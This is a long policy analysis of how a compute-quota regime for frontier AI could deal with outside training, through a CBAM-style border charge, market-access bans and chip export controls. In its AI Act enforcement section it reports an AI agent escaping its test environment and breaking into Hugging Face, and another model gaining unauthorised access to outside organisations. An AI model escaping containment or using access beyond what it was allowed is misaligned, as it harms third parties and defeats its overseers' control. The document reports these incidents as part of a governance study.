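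Verification has taken a lot of work in the first year. SMM's *CBAM Costs Are Taking Effect, Verification Capacity Lags* describes a shortage of verification capacity affecting Asian stainless steel exporters. Importers without verified data use the default values. IISD's *Navigating EU Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism* (2026) estimates that these add €87–150 to a tonne of Vietnamese flat-rolled steel, equivalent to a 12–22% tariff, and that using verified data would usually cost much less. But Neder's *A guide to the EU CBAM* (2026), written for Sandbag, finds that default values may be cheaper for flat steel exports of less than 550 tonnes a year, presumably because small exporters have fewer tonnes to spread the cost of verification over.

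On 1 December 2026, negotiators for EU governments and the European Parliament agreed to extend the charge to 417 more product codes from 2028, mostly for industrial goods with a high steel and aluminium content. Without the extension, a manufacturer could avoid the charge by making parts abroad from untaxed steel and importing them. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), a product qualifies if carbon makes up at least 5% of its cost, imports supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production emits at least 150,000 tonnes. The annual value of covered imports would rise from €111 billion to €265 billion.

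Silva (2026) reports in *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause* that the Commission had proposed about 180 products and the Parliament 457. Reuters (2026) reports in *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* that the deal also allows temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". Both institutions still have to formally adopt the deal.

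Extending the list does not help European exporters. CBAM applies only to imports, so a European steelmaker that sells in Brazil pays for its emissions while a local competitor may not. Free allocation protects exports too, because it depends on how much steel a plant makes, not where the steel goes. The Commission has proposed a temporary fund for industries that remain at risk of leakage as free allowances end, according to EY (2025). According to *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), the Commission's July 2026 review of the carbon market and a draft by the Parliament's lead negotiator would also increase free allocation.

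Foreign producers can also send their cleanest goods to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere. Neder estimates that Chinese exporters would face €1,385 million a year in fees by 2034 if their goods had average emissions, but only €303 million if they reserved their lowest-carbon products for Europe. This would be easy for steel, since the covered exports are only 0.8% of China's flat steel production. Exporters could lower their fees by redirecting clean steel they already make, without reducing China's emissions.

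### A compute border charge, step by step

No government has a border charge on compute. One that copied CBAM would apply to AI models and services sold in member countries if their training took place outside the regime and used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The seller would declare the FLOP used in training, or accept a high default value. It would then subtract an adjustment for any quota that members give away, deduct what it had paid under a similar quota elsewhere, and pay the members' quota price on the rest.

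If a developer in the fifth country trained a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and paid for no quota there, it would owe a border charge of $600 million, at $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP. This assumes that licensees pay for their quota. If members gave licensees all their quota free, equal treatment would mean charging foreign developers nothing. Free allocation and a border charge are substitutes, which is why the EU reduces free allocation as it phases in its border charge.

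The first difficulty in applying the charge is that training is a one-off cost. An importer that doubles its steel imports needs twice as many certificates, but the $600 million covers a single run, however many users the model has. If members charged the full amount for entry, a developer that expected to earn $300 million from customers in member countries would not enter, while one that expected to earn $10 billion would be little affected.

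Members could instead charge in proportion to the share of a model's revenue that comes from member countries. If that share were 10%, the developer would owe $60 million. Nobody knows a model's total revenue until the developer retires it, but regulators could estimate it and correct the bill each year. Open-weight models are harder to charge for, because most of the revenue may go to other companies that host them. Many users also run these models on their own machines, where there is no sale to charge.

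Models built from other models cause a similar problem. CBAM counts the emissions in a product's ingredients, such as the pig iron in steel. A tonne of pig iron goes into one batch of steel, but a thousand developers can start from the same open-weight model. If each had to declare all the compute used to train the original model, members would charge for the same compute a thousand times. If none had to, a developer could train a large model, release it through a subsidiary, sell a version with 1% more training and pay only for the extra 1%.

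### Finding out how much compute a model used

CBAM requires foreign producers to calculate emissions for each installation, as the National Law Review explains, and a verifier can visit the plant to check them. For a steel plant, the chemistry of steelmaking and the plant's purchases of coal and ore make it hard to report an implausibly low figure.

A finished model does not contain a record of the FLOP used to train it. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. By this rule, a model with 500 billion parameters takes 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens, and 1.5 × 10²⁶ on 50 trillion. Only the second run exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold, but both would produce files of the same size. Customers of a closed model cannot see the file at all. Testing a model's abilities would not show how much compute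 was used either, because those abilities may come more from good algorithms or distillation than from a large run.

High default values would help, as they do for steel. Members could assume that a developer had used as much compute as the largest data centre in its country could supply. For a site like Huawei's at Horinger, that is about 10²⁷ FLOP in nine months, which would mean a charge of $1 billion. A developer that had used only 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could save $800 million by opening its records to an auditor. But the auditor would have to check that the records were complete and that the developer had not done part of the training on an undisclosed cluster. A country that did not want the audit might not let the auditor in. Members could still collect the default charge, but they would not know how large the training run had been.

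### Collecting the charge without customs

The EU can enforce CBAM at the border because only an authorised importer may bring in the covered goods. When a user in Texas sends a question to a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the answer comes back over the internet without a customs declaration.

Collecting the charge is probably the easiest problem to solve for paid services. The EU already requires foreign companies to register and pay value-added tax on digital services they sell to European consumers. Members of the quota regime could collect a compute charge in the same way, at least from large companies that want to keep their customers. But a compute charge would also require a reliable figure for FLOP, whereas value-added tax is a percentage of the invoice price.

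The charge would miss AI that a foreign company uses to make something else. An engineering firm in the fifth country could use an uncharged model to design a machine and then export the machine, or just the drawings. The EU faced this problem with steel and responded with its 417 product codes. Regulators can weigh the steel in a machine, but they would find it much harder to work out how much of its design came from a model, and which model.

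### Why a charge does not work as a cap

Even a charge that members could calculate and collect perfectly would allow training that a safety cap is meant to prevent. CBAM lets importers bring in any amount of carbon-intensive steel if they pay the charge. This fits a carbon market, where European companies can also pay to emit more.

A limit on the compute used in a single training run doesn't put a price on compute, so a border adjustment would have no domestic cost to match. The equivalent treatment for a foreign model trained above the limit would be to keep it off the domestic market.

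A yearly total produces a price, but charging foreign developers that price would not bring them under the cap. The foreign run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP would come on top of everything licensees were allowed. Members could avoid this by making foreign developers buy rights from the same fixed pool as licensees. The run would then use a tenth of the 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP available that year, and licensees would have to train less. This would cap the compute behind all models sold in member countries, but the members' own share would shrink whenever a foreign developer bought in.

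Neither version would affect models that are not sold in member countries. An army could train one for its own use, or a company could keep one private to speed up its research. For developers that do sell in member countries, the charge might be too small to matter. The $600 million is 2% of the $30 billion that the first phase of Stargate UAE will cost. Members could raise the charge far above the quota price, but that penalty would be harder to defend under trade law than a charge that matches domestic costs.

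### A regime that aims at fair competition

A border charge makes more sense if members want to stop foreign developers from gaining an unfair advantage and can accept that some large runs will happen abroad. Mohammed Chahim, who led the CBAM negotiations for the European Parliament, described the deal as making exporters "pay the same carbon price as European producers", according to Silva. A compute charge could work similarly if members capped total yearly compute and let developers trade quota, but set no limit on single runs. A licensee could then train a model of any size if it bought enough quota, and the charge would make its foreign competitors bear a similar cost.

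The charge would also reduce the savings from moving abroad. For example, a company might avoid $2 billion a year in quota costs by leaving. If it earned 70% of its revenue in member countries and they charged in proportion to sales, it would owe them $1.4 billion and save only $600 million, before the costs of moving. Errors in the declared FLOP would matter less than under a safety regime, because they would lead to an incorrect bill rather than an undetected frontier model.

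Exports would still be a problem, probably a larger one than for steel. A licensee would pay for its whole training run regardless of where its customers were, while a foreign competitor would pay only in proportion to the share of its sales made in member countries. Members could refund part of a licensee's quota costs in proportion to its foreign sales, but this would give licensees less reason to limit their training.

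The charge would also work only if the cap were fairly loose. Under a tight cap, a customer might pay an extra 5% for a foreign model that no licensee had enough quota to train.

A cap on inference, like Bornstein and Bedi's, would suit a border charge much better. Each answer uses its own compute, just as each tonne of steel has its own emissions, so a foreign company's bill would grow with its sales. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an average query to a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. At a charge of $100 million per 10²⁶ FLOP, the company would owe 0.08 cents per query, or $800,000 per billion queries.

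## Market-access conditions on AI trained outside the regime

Members could bar a foreign developer from selling its model in their markets, instead of charging for the compute used to train it. Such a market-access condition suits a safety limit much better than a charge, because nobody can buy an exemption. But it only hurts developers that want to sell in those markets. No government yet bars AI products because of how much compute went into them, so the evidence comes from a proposal for a similar system, the EU's AI Act and trade disputes over other goods.

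### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, not companies. It would work in five steps:

1. The IAIO and national regulators agree on minimum safety standards. These might require licences for models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips.
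2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and regulates its own companies. A small country can ask the IAIO to do the monitoring.
3. The IAIO certifies a country if its laws meet the standards and its regulators can enforce them.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They can also stop exporting AI chips to those countries.
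5. In a stronger version of the scheme, a country must write these trade restrictions into its own law to be certified.

Market-access conditions on AI are modeled on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country oversees its airlines. The US aviation regulator can ban a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country falls short of the agency's standards. China and the EU have related policies. The agency doesn't need the power to punish anyone, because access to large markets is enough of an incentive.

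Trager and colleagues give a practical reason for certifying countries. International inspectors who examined a frontier developer closely would learn valuable secrets, and the developer's government would worry that the inspectors might pass them to rivals. If national regulators inspect the developers, the IAIO only has to check the regulators.

The fifth step addresses a common weakness of international agreements. Punishing a country that breaks the rules burdens the government that does it, so each government would prefer to leave it to the others. If every member's law already contains the ban, governments have to act to avoid enforcing it. This would matter most when a banned foreign model was much better than anything the licensees could offer, since members' own businesses would then lobby to use it. But Trager and colleagues warn that the stronger version would be harder to launch,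 and that the departure of a few key markets could set off a cascade that weakened or ended it.

The proposal sets safety standards but does not cap training, so applying it to a quota extends the idea. Under that extension, the IAIO would certify only countries that limit their developers' training about as strictly as members do. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as the military or intelligence services.

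### How the EU enforces the AI Act

The EU AI Act is the closest existing law. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Act applies to foreign providers if they offer AI systems in the EU or if organisations there use their systems' outputs. Market access under the Act depends on the provider and its model, whereas under Trager and colleagues' proposal it depends on the country they come from. A Chinese developer that meets the Act's requirements may therefore sell in Europe even if China has no similar law.

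Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, but its AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. The European Commission says the office will still try "technical compliance dialogues" first. If those are not enough, the office can demand information, require a company to reduce a risk, or ask the company to withdraw or recall a model.

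So far, enforcement has mostly consisted of requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that dozens of companies received them.

The AI Office has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents last summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the companies volunteered documents that the AI Office found insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers such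 incidents. According to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026), a Commission spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases".

In late November, campaigners and some members of the European Parliament were still urging the EU to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their open letter, in which they also point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use, among other things. A quota regime would need that capacity from the first day. The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The campaign group Pour Demain recommends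 at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### Whether companies have stayed in the European market

Companies have sometimes kept models out of Europe, but mostly because of an older law. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU (about 26% for Meta) and 7% in the UK. According to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*, Meta withheld a version of its Llama model that could process images, blaming the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation, but planned to release it in the UK, which has similar data protection laws.

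GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. The four companies didn't delay or withhold any publicly released model in the EU in the first five months of 2026. But the study ended before the AI Office could fine anyone, and according to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later.

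There is less evidence about compliance. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million project descriptions, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes on Hugging Face. Only about 1,500 of these mentioned the Act, and the compliance statements were mostly about who was responsible rather than how anyone complied. Most projects on the platform are small, so this is weak evidence about frontier developers.

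The large companies' willingness to stay in Europe is also weak evidence of how they would respond to a quota. Writing documentation and answering the AI Office's questions cost a frontier developer very little compared with losing its European customers, and no developer has yet had to choose between the European market and a larger training run.

### When one market's rules bind companies elsewhere

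Rules in a large market can sometimes change what companies do in other countries without banning anything there. If making one product that meets the strictest rules is cheaper than making two versions, companies may sell the strict version everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules come from the EU, and it is known as the California effect when they come from California.

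Josephson, in *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bradford's five conditions to AI. The market must be large, its regulators must be capable, and its lawmakers must want strict rules. Companies must also be unable to escape the rules by moving whatever is regulated, and making separate versions for different markets must cost more than making one. Josephson estimates the chance that three kinds of Californian rule would change products elsewhere:

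| Kind of rule | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Privacy rules on training data | About 80% |
| Safety features for models above a compute threshold | About 20% |
| Rules based on risk, like the EU's | About 80% |

These are one researcher's judgements, made before the AI Act became law. Privacy rules score well because a developer cannot easily separate Californians' data from everyone else's, and would have to train a second model to leave it out. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence for this from Europe, finding that AI companies around the world still use the language of the EU's data protection law in their privacy policies. Only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act, but the EU could not yet enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

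Josephson gives two main reasons for the low estimate for compute rules. The first is that the public did not seem to want them. That reason is weaker now, since California passed a frontier-safety law in 2025 for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The second is that a developer could save a copy of a model before training crosses the threshold, then sell that copy in California and the finished model everywhere else.

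A developer outside the regime could comply with a ban on large models by changing what it sells in member countries, without reducing the compute it uses for training. This would be a serious problem for a quota. Suppose members bar any model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer in the fifth country could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, save a copy halfway and sell that copy to members' customers. It could also distil the finished model into a smaller one that was better than the saved copy but still under the limit.

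Members could avoid this with a broader ban, at the cost of excluding more products:

| What members bar | A small version of an oversized model | Other products of a developer with an oversized internal model | Products of a non-member's developer that keeps to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained above the limit | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| All AI from a developer that exceeds the limit anywhere | Barred | Barred | Allowed |
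| All AI from uncertified countries | Barred | Barred | Barred |

### When exclusion deters a developer

A ban on all of a developer's products works as a deterrent if the profits it would lose in member countries are larger than the profits it would gain elsewhere by training beyond the cap. Let P be the yearly profit it expects if it keeps to the cap, m the share of P that comes from member countries, and g the fraction by which a larger model would raise its profits wherever it could still sell. After exclusion, it loses mP in member countries and gains g(1 − m)P elsewhere, so the ban deters it if:

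mP > g(1 − m)P, or g < m / (1 − m)

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year, 60% of it in member countries. Exclusion would cost it $6 billion and leave it with $4 billion. To be worth the exclusion, the larger model would have to raise that $4 billion by more than 150%, to over $10 billion. If the developer has a quarter of the non-member market, and profits there grow only with its share, it would need more than 62% of that market. For most companies this would be a strong deterrent, far stronger than the $600 million border charge in the earlier example.

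It is weaker if members might not find out. Let p be the chance that they discover the larger run and exclude the developer. If they don't, it sells the better model everywhere. The developer's expected profit is then (1 + g)(1 − pm)P, and the ban deters it if:

g < pm / (1 − pm)

| Share of profits from member countries | Increase needed if discovery is certain | Increase needed if the chance is 50% |
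|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 5% |
| 20% | 25% | 11% |
| 60% | 150% | 43% |
| 80% | 400% | 67% |

For the developer with 60% of its profits in member countries, a 50% chance of discovery lowers the profit increase it needs to break even from 150% to 43%. Members could use fines to make up for the lower chance of discovery, but only if the company has assets they can reach.

The share m differs a lot between developers. A licensee that moved abroad would probably still earn most of its profits in rich member countries, so exclusion would be a good deterrent to leaving. A developer that had always been in the fifth country might earn only 10% of its profits from members, and an 11% increase in profits elsewhere would be enough to make the larger run worthwhile. Exclusion would also have little effect on a developer that gave its models away and earned almost nothing from foreign users.

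Developers may also look further ahead than a year. If a company expected the regime to collapse within two years, it would count only two years of lost sales. And if it thought the next model would let it automate its own research and outpace every competitor, it would expect g to be so large that no realistic m would deter it.

### A state programme with no foreign customers

A government that trains models for its own use sells nothing abroad, so m is zero. A ban on its models would cost it no revenue, so it will train them if it expects any net benefit.

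Certification by country changes this calculation, because other companies in the country would lose sales too. Suppose, using invented figures, that the country sells members $300 billion a year of goods and services that use its AI, at a profit margin of 10%. Exclusion would cost its companies up to $30 billion a year in profit, depending on whether they found other buyers. The government might give up the programme if it valued it at $20 billion a year, but not at $50 billion. A government that expected a decisive military advantage would probably value the programme at much more than $50 billion a year.

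Trager and colleagues exclude military and intelligence systems from their proposal because they expect agreement on military AI to take longer. A government could therefore exceed the limit in a military or intelligence programme without losing its certification. Members of a quota regime could include these systems, but they would then have to accept the same limit on their own armed forces, and inspectors would find military data centres especially hard to enter.

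### What a sales ban misses

Neither a sales ban nor a border charge affects a model that a company keeps for its own use. The AI Act may already cover some of these models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act's scope. He notes that OpenAI's own report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in to an "internal-only research model". Under a quota, a ban on all of a developer's products would give the developer a reason not to train such a model, but only if members could find out that the model existed.

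Open-weight models pose a different difficulty because a developer can't take back weights once it has published them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek released its R1 model and six smaller versions in January 2025. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 11 days after announcing the model.

Members could still forbid cloud companies to host a banned model, which would matter more for the largest models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so it needs at least 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people have that hardware at home, but many could run a small distilled version on a single computer. To stop them, governments would have to police downloads and private computers, which would be very intrusive and probably would not work.

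Foreign AI can also reach members inside ordinary goods. Trager and colleagues would require that any AI used to develop an imported product come from a certified country. The importer has little to prove if every step of the product's manufacture takes place in certified countries, because their own laws should already have kept uncertified AI out. But if most engineers in an uncertified country use a local chatbot, a strict rule would ban nearly everything that country makes. With China outside the regime, members would have to give up a huge amount of trade or ignore most violations. A narrower rule, covering only software, robots and other products that contain a working model, would be more realistic.

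### Proving where and how a model was trained

Members can also borrow chain-of-custody auditing from the timber trade. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies each company that handles its wood, because a buyer cannot tell from a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest. Trager and colleagues say that AI models may need this kind of auditing too, since certified and uncertified copies can look the same. They also note that developers can mark digital files to show who owns them and whether anyone has altered them.

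A mark can prove that a file has not changed since a regulator approved it, but not that the regulator knew about all the training behind it. As with a border charge, a developer could use a subsidiary to hide most of the training. Here, it would train the model a little more in a member country and register the result as a new local model. To prevent this, regulators would need the records of the whole run and would have to match them with the data centre's logs. A developer that could not account for its model from the first step would not get approval.

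In a certified country, regulators could do this through the data centre licences that Trager and colleagues propose, under which operators must report frontier training. But many countries are far from ready. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation, verification and compliance than in setting up institutions. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents. The IAIO could certify very few countries now if it set a high standard, but a certificate based on a low standard would not prove much about training.

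### Whether trade law allows it

Under the GATT, the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on goods, member countries may not normally ban imports from or exports to each other, and they have to treat similar products alike wherever they come from. The GATS, the WTO agreement on services, contains similar duties, but some apply only to sectors that a country has agreed to open. The GATS would probably matter more than the GATT for a model that customers use over the internet.

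In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that their trade restrictions are compatible with these rules. Both agreements let governments take measures necessary to protect life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. Both also let a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. To use the safety exception, members might have to pass a necessity test with four parts:

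1. how important the interest behind the measure is
2. how much the measure contributes to protecting it
3. how much the measure restricts trade
4. whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available

Trager and colleagues think the dangers of AI easily satisfy the first part of the test and would justify a severe restriction under the third. Whether a ban meets the other two parts depends on its design, but they expect one based on internationally agreed standards to pass if it is effective. They acknowledge that WTO panels have applied the test inconsistently, and that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI at all.

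The second part is harder for a quota to satisfy than they suggest. If a foreign developer would do the same training anyway to serve customers at home, barring its model does not make that training safer. Members could still argue that they were protecting their own citizens from an unsafe model, but then they would have to show that the model itself was dangerous. The legal case is therefore strongest against developers that exclusion would deter, and weakest against state programmes and companies with few customers in member countries.

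A challenger could also propose a border charge as a less restrictive alternative. Members would have a good answer, because an alternative must achieve their chosen level of protection, and a charge lets a developer pay to exceed the limit. That answer would fail if their aim were fair competition, which the safety exception does not cover.

The closest precedent for certifying countries is the WTO dispute over a United States ban on shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had insisted that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as their own, and had turned away shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the country had no certificate. The Appellate Body upheld the ban in 2001, after the United States agreed to accept programmes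 of comparable effectiveness.

A quota regime that barred every model from the fifth country, even those trained within the limit, would repeat the original mistake. Members could reduce the risk by admitting a developer that kept to the limit and opened its records, even if its government had not joined. They would also have to treat their own companies the same way. In a 2005 case about online gambling, the United States lost partly because it could not show that its ban applied equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

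Standards written by a small group of countries would not necessarily count as international under WTO law. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standard-setting body must be open to all WTO members. Trager and colleagues suggest that a few states could start the regime and admit others later. To meet the Appellate Body's test, the founders would need to let any WTO member join from the start.

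The security exception looks broader, but WTO panels have limited it. In 2019 a panel ruled that it could review a government's use of the exception, and that the clause Russia had invoked against Ukraine required a war or another emergency in international relations. The panel accepted Russia's defence. In 2022 panels rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel and aluminium met this condition. A race between rival powers to build superintelligence might qualify, but a disagreement with a friendly Gulf state over the size of a training run probably would not.

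The other border measures raise related problems:

| Measure | Main legal difficulty | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on models trained above the limit | Models with similar abilities may count as similar products, however much compute each used | Safety |
| Ban on all AI from uncertified countries | It excludes developers that keep to the limit | Safety, if members accept comparable rules |
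| Border charge on compute | The price of quota may not count as a domestic tax that members can match at the border | Equal treatment, if licensees pay as well |
| Chip export control | The GATT restricts export bans as well as import bans | Security |

Governments have already challenged similar policies at the WTO. China filed a complaint about American chip export controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to settle questions of national security. Russia challenged CBAM in May 2025. A ruling might not settle such a dispute, because the losing side can block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has not had enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019. The United States appealed in this way after losing the steel and aluminium cases. Members could therefore keep an illegal ban in place for years, but a country as large as China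 might retaliate without waiting for a ruling.

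## Chip export controls as a barrier to outside training

Chip export controls can stop a large training run before it starts, because a developer needs enough chips to do one whether it wants to sell the model, give the weights away or build it for an army. Border charges and sales bans apply to finished models, so they do not constrain a developer without customers in member countries. No government has used chip controls to protect a compute quota, but the United States has restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and that record is the best available evidence on how well they might work.

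### Controlling an input instead of a product

CBAM does nothing similar, because it doesn't affect steel that a Chinese mill sells in China. The carbon equivalent of a chip control would be a ban on selling coal to countries without a carbon price. It would probably fail, because many countries mine coal and the biggest users mostly have their own.

Nuclear policy offers a closer precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to a state unless that state accepts safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three.

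Chip controls are less targeted than the quota they would protect, however. The quota would leave inference and small training runs unlimited, but a country that cannot import chips would struggle with both. Members could reduce this problem by selling the country a limited number of chips or renting it chips that stay under their supervision.

### Who makes AI chips

| Step | Main suppliers | Where they are based |
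|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Silicon wafers and other equipment | Several firms | Japan, United States and others |

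Belfield concludes that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take an active part. These are not necessarily the countries that a quota would restrict most. Taiwan and the Netherlands have none of the five top frontier developers, so a quota could exclude them with little loss, but a regime would need them to control chips.

The United States can enforce much of a chip export control alone, because its foreign direct product rule applies American export law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this rule still applies worldwide to advanced computing chips. But if the United States stayed outside the quota, chip controls would be nearly useless, because the main non-member would be the country that designs the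 chips and already holds most of the world's AI compute.

Controls on different steps of the chip supply chain work at different speeds. A ban on chip sales takes effect with the next shipment, while a ban on lithography machines restricts only new factories, so its effect comes years later but probably lasts longer. A regime facing a country with its own chip industry would need both.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

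Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which countries could buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they regulated frontier AI properly. An International AI Agency would set the safeguards and check whether each country complied. A country that failed could apply again after changing its rules. Belfield would build the agreement up from existing export controls in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and sellers record each transfer in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it.
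2. Suppliers document each chip's chain of custody, and auditors make random checks.
3. Chips carry security features, such as a way to verify their location or limits on how many can work together.
4. Suppliers refuse large sales to countries outside the agency's system.

The agreement would affect very little of the chip trade. Belfield cites an estimate that advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 chips overall.

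Belfield's proposal addresses a problem very close to leakage. Belfield expects that countries with strict rules will not want to supply chips to a "compute haven", a country that would attract training by leaving it unregulated. The proposal's safeguards are risk assessments, security and testing, so a quota regime would have to add a limit on training compute to the conditions for buying chips.

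Belfield also argues that a country cannot rely on a stockpile of chips, because chips go out of date and developers must keep buying new generations to stay at the frontier. A quota would weaken this argument. If members' training runs stayed the same size, an outsider's old chips would not fall behind, and better algorithms would get more out of them every year. The old chips would still use more electricity than new ones and eventually break down, but a stockpile bought before the cap would stay useful for much longer than it would today.

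### The MIRI agreement and rented chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a much stricter regime that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Members would restrict exports of AI chips and the inputs for making them, locate existing chips, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At 40% efficiency, 16 H100s would need five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

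This agreement controls chip sales to keep every large group of chips where inspectors can see it. In effect, a buyer could have as many chips as it liked in a monitored facility but hardly any outside one.

This approach also covers rented chips. Inspectors would check what the chips in a facility are computing, at first in person and later through tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. A developer from a non-member could rent a thousand chips in a member country, but its training run would face the same limit as a local company's. Belfield would have cloud companies report large jobs to governments. A ban on chip sales needs a rule like this, because a developer that was refused 100,000 chips could otherwise rent them in a neighboring country.

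The two designs differ most over China. Belfield thinks the International AI Agency would probably start without China, so the chip controls would have to work against the country best able to make its own chips. The MIRI agreement depends on the United States and China leading together. Its drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

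### The AI Diffusion Rule

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the closest any government has come to Belfield's agreement. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, published it in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy advanced chips freely, while countries under an arms embargo, including China, could buy almost none.

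Most other countries had an allocation equivalent to about 50,000 H100s up to 2027. According to Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, each licensed sale counted against the host country's total. Data-centre companies that passed a security review received separate allocations or had no limit. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

At 40% efficiency, 50,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in nine months, which is also the largest run that members allow in the imagined regime. Members could use similar chip allocations to keep each non-member's largest run below their own. They would have to count every chip in each non-member country, including those of trusted companies, or ensure that these companies did not rent out their chips for larger runs.

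The Diffusion Rule never took full effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from the chip industry and from American partners and allies. BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026, including the control on model weights. The rule's tiers reflected how much Washington trusted each government. Tiers based on whether a country limits training would be easier to justify, although Belfield expects large importers such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia to resent those too.

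### Selling H200s to China

In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on China itself. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse any licence to sell China advanced chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which computes as fast as an H100 but has more and faster memory. Sellers had to meet several conditions:

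- American customers must not have to wait longer for chips because of the sale.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

None of these conditions limits how much training China can do. The ceiling on sales to China rises with American purchases, so if Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, it could ask to sell 500,000 to China. A quota regime would need to base the ceiling on the largest training run its members would accept outside the regime.

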